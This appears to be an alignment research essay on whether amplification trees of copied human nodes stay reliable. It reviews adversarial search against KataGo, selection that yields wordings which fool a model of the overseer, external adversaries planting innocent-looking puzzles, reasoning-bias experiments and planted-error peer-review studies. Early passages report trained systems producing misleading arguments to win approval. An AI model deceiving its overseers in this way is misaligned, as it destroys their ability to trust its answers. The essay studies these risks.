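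*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes how quickly a search found weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Researchers trained a second program to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and this opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. FAR.AI suggests that people may have comparable weaknesses that are harder to find, because experiments on people are expensive and researchers can't inspect a brain as they can a program.

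The search against KataGo rewarded the opponent for winning, but most programs a node might run don't select results for their effect on a reader. A program that factors a large number, for example, returns the factors regardless of how they affect the person who reads them. The risk is greater when influencing a reader helps a candidate meet the criterion. Suppose a node asks a program to try a billion wordings of a summary and return the one that a model of the exemplar rates as clearest. This applies about 30 bits of selection pressure. If one wording in 10,000 fools the model, the program will find about 100,000 such wordings and probably return one of them, unless sound wordings score just as well. The more closely the model imitates the exemplar, the more likely that wording is to fool the exemplar too.

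Udell's prover falls somewhere between these two examples. It searches for valid proofs, whether or not they would persuade anyone. But the node has asked it to find bad consequences, and a threat against him is a bad consequence, so the request makes such a threat a more likely output. Still, a proof can only derive what its premises imply, so the prover could return the threat only if the node's models already implied that someone was able and willing to carry it out.

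### Outside material

A node who needs facts will often look them up in sources whose writers may have worked hard to influence other readers. In the public transit example, a node estimating running costs might read the manufacturers' brochures. If those companies have spent years finding out which claims win contracts, the brochures have already been selected for persuading buyers. The tree gets the result of that selection even if its own nodes never compare more than two drafts.

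Many nodes may also rely on the same source. If ten copies of one person search for tram costs, they will probably use similar search terms and open the same top result. If that page is misleading, their parent receives ten figures that agree only because they share a bad source. Different people would vary more in what they read, though they might use the same search engine.

Somebody could also write material specifically to affect the tree, even if nobody running it intended this. An attacker who obtained a model of the exemplar could privately test thousands of messages on it and send only the one that worked best.

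### Does the harm need an adversary?

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that makes a model fail, often because someone has searched for one. The commenter who described attractors thinks such inputs are almost impossible to eliminate but not very important, because they probably won't appear unless a powerful adversary is looking for them. Attractors can appear without an adversary, though changes to the system can remove them more easily. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashed people into passing it on would make a poor attractor, since a slightly inaccurate copy would probably have no effect. The commenter instead expects attractors to be exaggerated versions of ordinary human behaviour. Udell agreed on reflection, provided that the tree doesn't create adversaries of its own.

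This argument is convincing about breadth, since honest nodes have no reason to write a bizarre string of characters that changes a reader's goals and are very unlikely to do so by chance. It is less convincing about selection. No one in Wen and colleagues' experiment was looking for misleading arguments, but training produced them because it rewarded approval and misleading arguments won approval. FAR.AI points out that the "adversary" may in practice be a relatively stupid optimization process. An ordinary training method can therefore select for harmful questions if it rewards text for its effect on a reader.

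FAR.AI is more optimistic about amplification than about many other training methods, because a node who wants a good answer has a reason to avoid questions that would make its copies fail. A model trained on a person's ratings, by contrast, is rewarded whenever it fools that person. FAR.AI subjectively rates the risk that one part of the system will exploit another as high for RLHF and scalable oversight, and medium for amplification by imitation. Nodes in amplification by imitation have little incentive to exploit each other but are well able to, because each node knows its own weaknesses and therefore those of its copies. FAR.AI also warns that a single adversarial part could "infect" the rest of the tree.

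A node can avoid only the questions it recognises as dangerous. Someone who knows that accounts of torture upset him can ask for the dates and leave out the descriptions. But he will still use a misleading framing if he doesn't realise that it misleads him, and the copy who receives the question won't notice either. The incentive FAR.AI describes therefore protects much better against known sources of distress than against unnoticed mistakes.

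Udell also reports Christiano's argument that safeguards should become more able to stop accidental harmful questions as trees grow. People design safeguards for that purpose, while nobody designs the accidental questions, so the safeguards should benefit more from extra computing power. Again, this is more persuasive about breadth than about selection. When nodes select for approval, extra computing power also lets them consider more candidates, which makes them more likely to choose one that fools the overseer.

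Another commenter objected that Udell had overlooked adversaries outside the tree. Another group's AI system could search for a message that looks innocent but leads a node working on it to produce a harmful question. The message might pose a puzzle whose solution is a misleading argument. A node checking incoming text would see only the puzzle, and honest copies further down would then work out the argument themselves. Udell's proposed rule against open-ended searches inside the tree wouldn't prevent this, because the search would have happened outside it.

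Udell replied that he had been assuming no AI-assisted adversary had access to the tree, and that he wanted it to withstand only what it might come across in its own research. A tree that reads the public web couldn't rely on that assumption, because its research would include pages that other people's AI systems had written.

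## Which ordinary questions reliably mislead careful people?

Some questions fool most people even though no adversary or optimization process produced them. Psychologists have collected these for half a century, and most take less than a minute to read. Here are six well-known ones, with answers below.

- A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost?
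- Four cards each have a number on one side and a colour on the other. The visible sides show 3, 8, green and brown. Someone claims that every card with an even number is green on the other side. Which cards could show that the claim is false?
- Linda is 31, single and outspoken. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement?
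- One per cent of 40-year-old women screened for breast cancer have it. The test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. If a woman's test is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?
- How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?
- A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. A contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, opens one of the other two and offers a switch. Should the contestant switch?

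### The answers, and how many people miss them

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05, but most people say the ball costs ten cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced this problem as one of three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, to measure whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind. Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies, most of them on this problem. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) reports that only 13% of one of their control groups solved it.

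The card puzzle is a version of the Wason selection task. Only the 8 and the brown card can disprove the claim, because only a card that is both even and brown would contradict it. Many people choose the green card, but it can't disprove the claim, which allows odd cards to be green too. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave this version to university students in Nairobi, and 14% chose exactly the right two cards.

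In Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), about 85% of students judged that a woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The cancer question is easiest to solve by counting. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. About 95 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. So 8 of the 103 positive tests, or 7.8%, are correct. People tend to give much higher figures because they neglect how rare the disease is. On problems of this kind, 11% of Enke and colleagues' students came within five percentage points of the right answer. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, gave a simpler version to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals.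 Eleven gave the right answer of about 2%, and the most common answer was 95%.

Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, found that when people are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", most answer "two" even though they know the story. The correct answer is none, because the ark was Noah's.

In the Monty Hall problem, the contestant should switch doors. The first choice is right one time in three, and the host doesn't change that by opening a losing door, so the remaining door has the car two times in three. Most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to have the car and keep their first choice. In Granberg and Brown's *The Monty Hall Dilemma* (1995), only about 13% of students switched.

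### Which errors depend on the wording

The bat-and-ball error is very robust, but how often people make it depends on the prices. In *Cognitive Reflection Test*, Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015) pooled 118 studies with 44,558 participants. Enke and colleagues' unpaid students got 34% of their two reflection questions right, close to the 36% that the pooled participants got right on the same questions. Meyer and Frederick found that as the price difference between the bat and the ball shrank, the share of right answers rose from 14% to 57%.

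They suggest this happens because people check their answers only roughly. A dollar and ten cents differ by 90 cents, which is close enough to a dollar to pass. If the two items instead cost $110 and the bat costs $10 more, the same quick subtraction gives $100 for the ball and $10 for the bat, which is obviously wrong because the bat should cost more. If this explanation is right, people catch absurd answers but miss plausible ones, even when the plausible answer is twice the true figure.

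The card task becomes much easier in a familiar setting, even though the logic is the same. Enke and colleagues asked students to imagine enforcing a minimum drinking age of 18 in a bar. The cards read "beer", "soda", "16 years old" and "25 years old", and 57% of students correctly chose "beer" and "16 years old". Presenting the medical problem as counts of women, with a diagram, raised the success rate only from 11% to 26%.

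Linda's case is more open to dispute, because some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. In experiments, people have made far fewer errors when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. The Moses question misleads people because Moses and Noah are similar figures, and people notice an unrelated name at once. In the game-show problem, a small change in the wording changes the right answer. If the host opens a door at random and happens to reveal a goat, switching gains nothing, because the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car.

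Irrelevant numbers can also mislead people. Enke and colleagues used the last digit of each student's phone number to assign them a number near 20 or near 80. They then asked whether some quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number. Students knew how their number had been chosen, yet those with the higher one gave estimates about 30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. A parent who mentions a rough guess in a subquestion could influence the answer in the same way.

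### What more effort achieves

People in experiments may get these questions wrong because they have little reason to try. Enke and colleagues tested this by offering 1,236 students a bonus for a right answer. Some could earn about $1.30 and others about $130, more than the median student's monthly income. The larger bonus made students spend 39% longer on the questions.

| Task | Right answers with the $1.30 bonus | Change with the $130 bonus | Largest gain consistent with the data |
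|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection questions | 38% | +9.9 points | 18 points |
| Medical-type problem, percentages | 11% | −2.7 points | 4 points |
| Medical-type problem, counts | 25% | +7.5 points | 18 points |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 points | 3 points |
| Cards, ages and drinks | 59% | +2.8 points | 14 points |

The last column is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Only the gain on the reflection questions was statistically significant, and the irrelevant numbers influenced answers as much as before. Economists and students who tried to predict the results expected the money to help much more than it did. Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people override a hasty answer but doesn't give them a method they lack. Across the tasks, each extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy.

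Warnings help a little with the bat-and-ball problem. Telling people that many get it wrong raised the success rate from 13% to 23%. Telling them that the answer is not ten cents raised it by roughly 16 to 23 percentage points in various experiments, but many people still failed. In a version that used dollars, Meyer and Frederick asked people to consider whether the answer could be five, and 31% got it right. They told one group the answer and asked them to type it in, and 23% still entered something else.

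That last result probably reflects inattention more than reasoning. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) notes that nobody was paid for accuracy and that some participants may have been joking, though it says this probably doesn't explain the results. A careful exemplar would surely type the number. The more worrying participants are those who read the hint, try again and still can't find the answer.

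Repeating the same questions doesn't reliably help either. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, studied 14,053 online workers who took the test up to 25 times. Scores rose by an average of 0.024 correct answers per attempt, a rate at which one extra correct answer would take more than forty attempts. The gain came entirely from the minority of workers who kept spending time on the questions.

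### Expertise and discussion

Training may help more than a bonus does. Philosophers are a good test of this because they practise spotting bad arguments. According to *One Way To Do Philosophy*, people with philosophical training scored up to three times better on reflection tests than people without it, though reflective people may also be more likely to choose philosophy.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested a different weakness by comparing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save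 and others read how many would die, though the outcomes were the same.

Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the wording was about lives saved and 79% when it was about deaths. For the other graduates, the figures were 43% and 83%. There is no single right answer, but if someone's choice depends on the wording, at least one of their answers doesn't reflect a settled view about the outcomes.

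The order of questions also mattered. Participants judged two actions that would each kill one person to save five from a runaway boxcar. One was pushing someone into its path, and the other was diverting it onto a track where it would hit someone else. Participants rated the two actions as morally equivalent 24% of the time if they saw the diversion first and 45% of the time if they saw the push first.

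Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave half the participants a 15-second delay before each question and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. These participants took nearly twice as long to answer but were just as susceptible. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these topics were also just as susceptible, although those subgroups were small. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than students did.

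One defence of the participants is that "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", which would make the certain option look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should affect people equally whether they see a scenario first or second, but choices in the second scenario moved towards those in the first. They allow that some other explanation might make the pattern rational. The 2015 study did not reproduce their finding in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012) that the order of the cases changed which general moral principles philosophers accepted.

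Discussion works better, at least on the card task. Moshman and Geil (1998) found in *Collaborative Reasoning* that 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If 9% of people can solve the task, only about 40% of such groups would contain a solver by chance. So the groups must have done more than adopt the answer of a member who already knew it. With only 20 groups, the 75% figure is uncertain, but the difference is too large to be luck.

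Copies of one person would probably gain less from talking than an ordinary group would. In an ordinary group, one member may suspect the brown card while another defends the green one, so they have to argue. Copies who all make the same choice have nothing to argue about unless someone assigns them different positions. That might work, since Moshman and Geil's groups seem to have benefited from the argument itself, but their results don't show whether it would.

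### The same errors inside a tree

A node would rarely receive one of these puzzles in its textbook form, but might well receive the same problem in another setting. Suppose a tree is managing the security of a computer network. One session in 10,000 is an intrusion, and an alarm detects 99% of intrusions but also goes off in 1% of harmless sessions. A node has to say how likely an alarm is to be real. In 10,000 sessions, the system will produce about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so about 1% of alarms are real. A node who makes the usual mistake will report 99%, and the parent may shut down the network.

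Costing a tram line involves similar traps. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* gives the example of a $100 loan repaid at $10 a month for a year. The effective annual rate is 41.3%, because the borrower returns most of the money well before the end of the year. Meyer predicts that people will answer 20%, because the repayments total $120, and will keep making this mistake after someone explains the logic. He bases this on the bat-and-ball results and doesn't report a test of it.

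Neither corrigibility nor voting catches these mistakes, because a node makes them in good faith and every other copy makes them too. A parent also can't easily screen out bad answers by asking the copies how sure they are. Students in Enke and colleagues' study rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 on both the reflection questions and the card tasks, although they got 61% of the reflection questions wrong.

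One of Meyer and Frederick's experiments suggests a way to catch such errors. They told some people that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10, and hardly anyone agreed that the prices differed by $100. Others had arrived at the same two prices by solving the problem wrongly, and three-quarters of them defended the claim that the prices differed by $100. A fresh copy who sees only the two prices would therefore probably notice the error, even though that copy would have made the same error on the original problem. But a parent who finds the answer plausible may not ask for that check.

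Framing is harder to check by arithmetic. A parent might ask whether a transit plan that preserves 200 of 800 bus routes is acceptable, or whether the same plan, described as cutting 600, is. Giving each version to a separate node could expose the problem if their answers conflict, but it wouldn't settle which answer the exemplar would endorse.

### What is left after warnings, tools and time

A good exemplar would do better than the people in these experiments, most of whom had no special training and spent a few minutes at most on each question. The choice of person also matters, since Enke and colleagues quote average scores on Frederick's test of 73% at MIT and 19% at the University of Toledo. An exemplar who has studied these errors, has a day to work and can run programs should solve nearly all the textbook items. The bat-and-ball problem takes one equation, the cancer problem takes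 a table of counts, and the game-show problem takes a short simulation. The mathematician Paul Erdős reportedly refused to believe that switching doors was better until a friend showed him such a simulation.

But the exemplar has to know when to use these tools. In experiments, researchers attach a warning to a particular question. A node handling one of a million subquestions gets no such warning, and a note on every question saying that many people get it wrong would soon lose its effect. Routine checks, such as always converting percentages into counts, don't require the exemplar to suspect an error, but they cover only the kinds of error that someone has already identified. Textbook illusions are all errors of this kind, since a puzzle enters a textbook only after someone has worked out the right answer.

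None of these experiments measures how many questions a well-prepared exemplar would still get wrong every time, which is the number that matters for an amplification tree. Enke and colleagues' students were well paid and had up to 100 minutes for the whole session, but nobody used all of it. Those offered the large bonus spent an average of about seven minutes on the percentage version of the medical-type problem. If each extra minute really added a percentage point, an hour would help a great deal, but that figure is only a correlation, and it comes from people who stopped long before an hour.

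Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers came closest to the ideal on expertise, but the wording of the disease question still changed their choices by 47 percentage points. They fell far short on time, though, since even participants asked to reflect typically spent little more than a minute on each scenario. Nobody had a day to rewrite the question both ways, compare the answers and work out why they differed.

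## How often do planted errors and nonsense get past expert reviewers?

Unlike most people in the puzzle experiments, peer reviewers know the subject, choose their own methods and can spend hours on one paper. Their job resembles a parent node's, because they read someone else's finished work and decide whether to rely on it. Researchers have tested how well they do this by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers reported.

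### Planted errors in medical papers

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight errors into a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of the 221 who replied, nobody found more than five errors and 16% found none. *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), by Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues, reported on 203 reviewers for the Annals of Emergency Medicine who assessed a made-up manuscript. The largest of these experiments was *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), in which Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three test papers to 607 BMJ reviewers. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review.

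| Test paper | Main errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | 3 to 4 | about a third |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Baxt and colleagues also planted 13 minor errors, and Schroter and colleagues planted five in each paper.

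A journal doesn't need each reviewer to find every error, since one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper. Most of Baxt and colleagues' reviewers recommended rejection, although 68% didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In the BMJ experiment, reviewers most often found the biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected the papers reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject them. Some reviewers may have stopped listing problems once they had a reason to reject, so the averages could understate how many errors they would have found if asked to list them all.

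Attempts to improve detection mostly failed. Godlee and colleagues hid the authors' identities from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Every group found an average of between 1.7 and 2.1 errors, and reviewers who weren't told the authors' identities had about half the odds of recommending rejection. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers a workshop and others a self-study package. Both groups found more major errors than untrained reviewers, but ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, notes that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

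Other evidence on training is also discouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers. It found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was imprecise. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) examined 2,856 reviews that editors had rated for quality, and found that neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted a better review. A developer who picked an exemplar by credentials might therefore not get a good checker.

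Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, objected in Times Higher Education that artificial studies like these leave out the social context of peer review. Real reviewers work alongside editors and other reviewers, and authors reply to their criticisms. Her objection is fair when the figures are used to judge journals, but it matters less for a parent node, who may have only one short answer and no way to question whoever wrote it.

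### Hoaxes

Hoaxes are more famous than the planted-error experiments but provide weaker evidence, because they rarely include a comparison group. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, arguing that quantum gravity had progressive political implications. He had deliberately filled it with nonsense about physics and mathematics. The journal didn't use outside referees at the time, so no physicist checked it. The episode shows that one group of editors trusted an expert on a subject they didn't know, but not how often editors do this or whether editors in other fields would have done better.

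In 2005 three students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that assembles grammatical but meaningless computer science papers. A conference accepted one as a "non-reviewed" paper, so it didn't fool any reviewer. Other people then used the program to add to their publication lists. By 2014 the computer scientist Cyril Labbé had found more than 120 such papers in the catalogues of Springer and the IEEE, two large publishers. In 2021 Cabanac and Labbé counted 243 across the literature, or about 75 per million papers in computing. So nonsense can get into print and stay there, but nobody knows how many SCIgen papers reviewers rejected, or how many of the published ones they read.

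For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), John Bohannon sent versions of a fake paper on a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals, which charge authors instead of readers. The paper claimed that the drug worked better at higher doses, but its own graph contradicted this. By the time he published his results, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Most of these decisions came without any sign of review. Of the 106 journals that did show signs of review, about 70% accepted the paper.

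Only 36 of Bohannon's 304 submissions drew comments that recognised any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway. In an amplification tree, a parent who ignores a valid warning is likewise as dangerous as one who never gets it. Bohannon didn't send the paper to subscription journals, so his results can't show that open-access journals are worse than them. Journals that earn a fee for each acceptance also have a motive to overlook errors, which an honest node doesn't have.

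In 2018 Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian revealed that they had written 20 hoax papers for journals in fields such as gender studies. Journals had accepted seven, seven were still under consideration and six had failed. One of the accepted papers reported invented observations of dogs in parks. Reviewers usually can't tell whether someone made up their data, so accepting that paper was partly a failure to detect lying. The hoaxers also revised papers in response to reviewers' comments, which may have made the papers more reasonable. They sent no sincere papers for comparison and no hoaxes to other fields, so we can't tell from the acceptances how well the reviewers separated good work from bad.

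### What AI reviewers find

The main recent starting point for AI checking is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024). They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then asked other programmers to review it. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, each caught substantially more of the bugs than the reviewers did.

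CriticGPT also helped human reviewers. Those who started from its comments wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and included fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. In another test, the model critiqued answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed that there was a substantial one 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second rater marked such answers down similarly only 6% of the time. Part of the gap is probably due to case selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which the model had reported a problem.

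By 2026 researchers were testing models on whole scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, and its errors included false claims, broken proofs and flawed experiments. The best system caught 71.6%. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best systems caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% of those in machine learning. Blatant errors were generally easier to find than subtle ones.

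These rates are more than twice those of the BMJ reviewers, but the errors, fields and scoring differed, and none of the three studies gave its planted errors to human experts for comparison. Results also vary widely between tasks and models. *ProReviewer* (2026), which used a small model, caught only 27% of logical errors planted in 115 papers, but still beat a system built on a model about fifty times larger. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, found that an AI code review tool often missed critical security flaws and commented mostly on things like style and typos.

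A reviewer who complains about everything will find many errors, so detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and one version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on his ten papers. Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the systems clean copies and found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and that 83.2% of the problems it flagged in published AI papers were genuine.

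Giving people an AI assistant doesn't always improve their judgement. Jain and colleagues asked people to check facts in AI-written sentences. When the assistant showed its verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence worked better. With that help, people judged the cases where the AI was least confident, and the AI judged the rest. The combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The benefit of the evidence disappeared as people gained practice.

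Shi and colleagues found that unaided groups correctly judged 89.7% of unsafe plans written for AI agents, while groups with two kinds of AI help correctly judged 81.2% and 84.9%. The aided groups were better at recognising safe plans, so the help may have made them more trusting, though the comparison was not randomised. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a controlled trial of AI feedback for paper reviewers, with 50 students as participants.

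### How many reviewers would be enough?

The BMJ reviewers found 2.58 of nine major errors in the first paper, or 28.7%. Suppose every reviewer has that chance, d, of noticing a particular error, independently of the others. The formula for at least one failure in a tree then also gives the chance that at least one of n reviewers catches the error:

1 − (1 − d)^n

If each reviewer independently had a 28.7% chance of catching an error, fourteen reviewers would be enough for a 99% chance that at least one catches it, since log(0.01)/log(1 − 0.287) is 13.6. Four would be enough at a detection rate of 71.6%, the rate of Nguyen and colleagues' best system.

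An average detection rate doesn't apply equally to every error. Suppose half the errors are easy, with a 50% chance that a given reviewer notices them, and half are hard, with a 7% chance. The average is still about 28.5%. Fourteen reviewers will almost certainly catch an easy error, but they have only a 64% chance of catching a hard one. Raising that chance to 99% would take 64 reviewers, and no number of reviewers would catch an error that none of them can see.

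If the fourteen reviewers are copies who notice exactly the same errors, together they find 28.7%, the same as one reviewer alone. Litvak found something close to this with AI models. When he ran the same models on the same papers three times, the extra runs found no additional errors.

Pooling different reviewers works better, but still much less well than we would predict if their results were independent. The predictions in the table below assume that each reviewer's chance of success is the same for every item.

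| Reviewers combined | One reviewer | Prediction if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, 11 AI systems, any one catches the error | 71% (best) | 99.98% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 6 AI models, any one catches the error | 71.6% (best) | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, about 5 people, majority verdict | 75.1% (average) | about 90% | 80.6% |

Seven errors escaped all of Litvak's systems. If the systems had failed independently, the chance of even one error doing so would have been about 1.5%. In all seven cases, Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. In one, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Ought's judges also failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing.

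Some of these shared misses may not be real failures. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged that two weren't errors and five were ambiguous. If that sample is typical, doubtful cases make up about 17% of the test, roughly the share that all six models missed. But the models may have caught some of the doubtful cases, so this is only a partial explanation. Litvak also didn't check all of his planted errors by hand.

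People and models seem to miss different things. Shi and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model, and at 0.60 between two different models. Nguyen and colleagues found that human reviewers wrote most of the comments about a paper's novelty and overall worth, while AI systems concentrated on technical details. The benefit of combining them disappears if everybody reads the same AI report first. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* suggests giving such a report to only one of two reviewers, so that they don't both miss the same things.

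### How far the results carry over to a tree

Journal reviewers are busy and usually assume that authors are honest. In the BMJ training trial they spent just under two hours on a paper, whereas a node might have a day. A developer could also tell every node to assume that something in the answer is wrong. The human experiments hardly test the effect of such an instruction. Godlee and colleagues found no clear difference between reviewers who knew they were in a study and those who didn't, but being told about a study is a weak prompt compared with being told to expect errors.

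Detailed instructions help some models. Zubeldia and colleagues first used a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee's report, then gave the same models 978 lines of instructions on what to check. On the astrophysics papers, detection rose from 11.9% to 37.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 36.7% to 53.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. It hardly changed for GPT-5.5, which was already at 60.5%. Prompting a reviewer to look for errors seems to help most when the reviewer wouldn't otherwise have looked for them.

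A suspicious parent also raises many false objections when most answers are sound. Suppose 1% of the answers in a tree are bad, and the parent objects to 72% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Only about 7% of its objections would be right. The parent would need some way to investigate its objections, or it would soon learn to ignore them. A parent may also feel sure that an argument is wrong without being able to find the step that fails.

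Nodes see much less context than reviewers, and several results suggest this matters. On the astrophysics papers, the system that Zubeldia and colleagues built to retrieve and read the cited works caught 46.7% of misreported citations, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that broke rules specific to a trade. One program called for aircraft maintenance only when flight hours and number of flights had both passed their limits, though either should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how specialised the rule was. A node who isn't given the rule has no reason to object to the code.

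Reviewing a paper in pieces can still work if each piece comes with enough context. Nguyen and colleagues' best system read papers one passage at a time, along with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of definitions and claims. With GPT-5.5 it caught 71.6% of errors, compared with 59.8% when the model read the whole paper at once. Nearly all the improvement was in errors of argument or experimental design, while errors in individual equations stayed about as hard to find. In a tree, someone has to write the summary, and anything left out of it becomes an omission, the kind of error that reviewers find hardest to notice. Findings can also get lost on their way up the tree. *ProReviewer* sometimes identified an error in its working notes and then left it out of the final review.

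In the earlier model of spreading errors, a parent with ten subquestions had to neutralise more than nine in ten bad answers to stop failures growing from level to level. If parents caught errors at the BMJ reviewers' rate, and every missed error corrupted the parent's answer, each bad answer would have a 71% chance of spreading. With ten subquestions, bq would be about 7, far above the threshold of 1. At the 72% detection rate of the best single AI systems on most of these tests, it would be about 2.8. Only Litvak's pool of eleven systems, which caught 93%, would bring it below 1. The pool did so well because its systems differed from one another, which copies of a single exemplar do not. The real values of bq would be lower in every case, because many missed errors would be harmless.

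## Can distressing material impair a person's judgement?

The reviewers in those experiments were presumably calm, but the person at a node may not be. Christiano gives the example of a person who considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture, panics and answers irrationally. The person has a strong reaction but can't break it down into steps that someone else could check.

Distress could worsen a person's answer by making it harder to hold an argument in mind. It could also bias their judgement, as when anger makes a suspect look guiltier. Repeated exposure may do lasting harm, but the immediate effects matter more in an amplification tree because each node answers only one question.

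### Short-term effects of stress on reasoning

Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. The experiments compared stressed and unstressed people on abilities that careful reasoning depends on, including working memory (holding information in mind and updating it) and cognitive flexibility (switching to a new rule when the old one no longer applies). The effect size, g, is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

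| Ability | Effect of stress (g) | Average stressed person's percentile among unstressed people |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, all tasks | −0.20 | 42nd |
| Working memory, demanding tasks | −0.30 | 38th |
| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | 38th |
| Ignoring distractions | −0.21 | 42nd |
| Holding back a habitual response | +0.30 | 62nd |

The percentiles assume that scores follow a bell curve. Without stress, the average person would be at the 50th percentile, so the losses are modest. On one ability, people did better under stress. On easy working memory tasks, the loss was close to zero. The flexibility result is the least certain, because it comes from only six experiments with 280 people.

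The losses were larger in experiments that better excluded other influences, such as medication and smoking. For the best-controlled experiments, Shields and colleagues estimated that stress reduced flexibility, and working memory on demanding tasks, by about half a standard deviation. That would put the average stressed person at about the 30th percentile of unstressed people.

Most of this evidence comes from stressors other than reading, typically ones like putting a hand in icy water or giving a speech to unfriendly judges. Shields and colleagues rated severity from 0, for stressors like upsetting videos, to 4, for those like an hour as a mock prisoner of war. Working memory impairment grew by about 0.13 standard deviations with each step up the scale. An upsetting document would presumably rate near the bottom, so the averages may overstate the effect of text on a node.

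The impairment may continue after the person stops reading. Working memory was worse in experiments with a longer gap between the stressor and the test, but this may be because those experiments also tended to be better controlled. A person with only fifteen minutes at a node couldn't take a break before answering, as someone with a whole day could.

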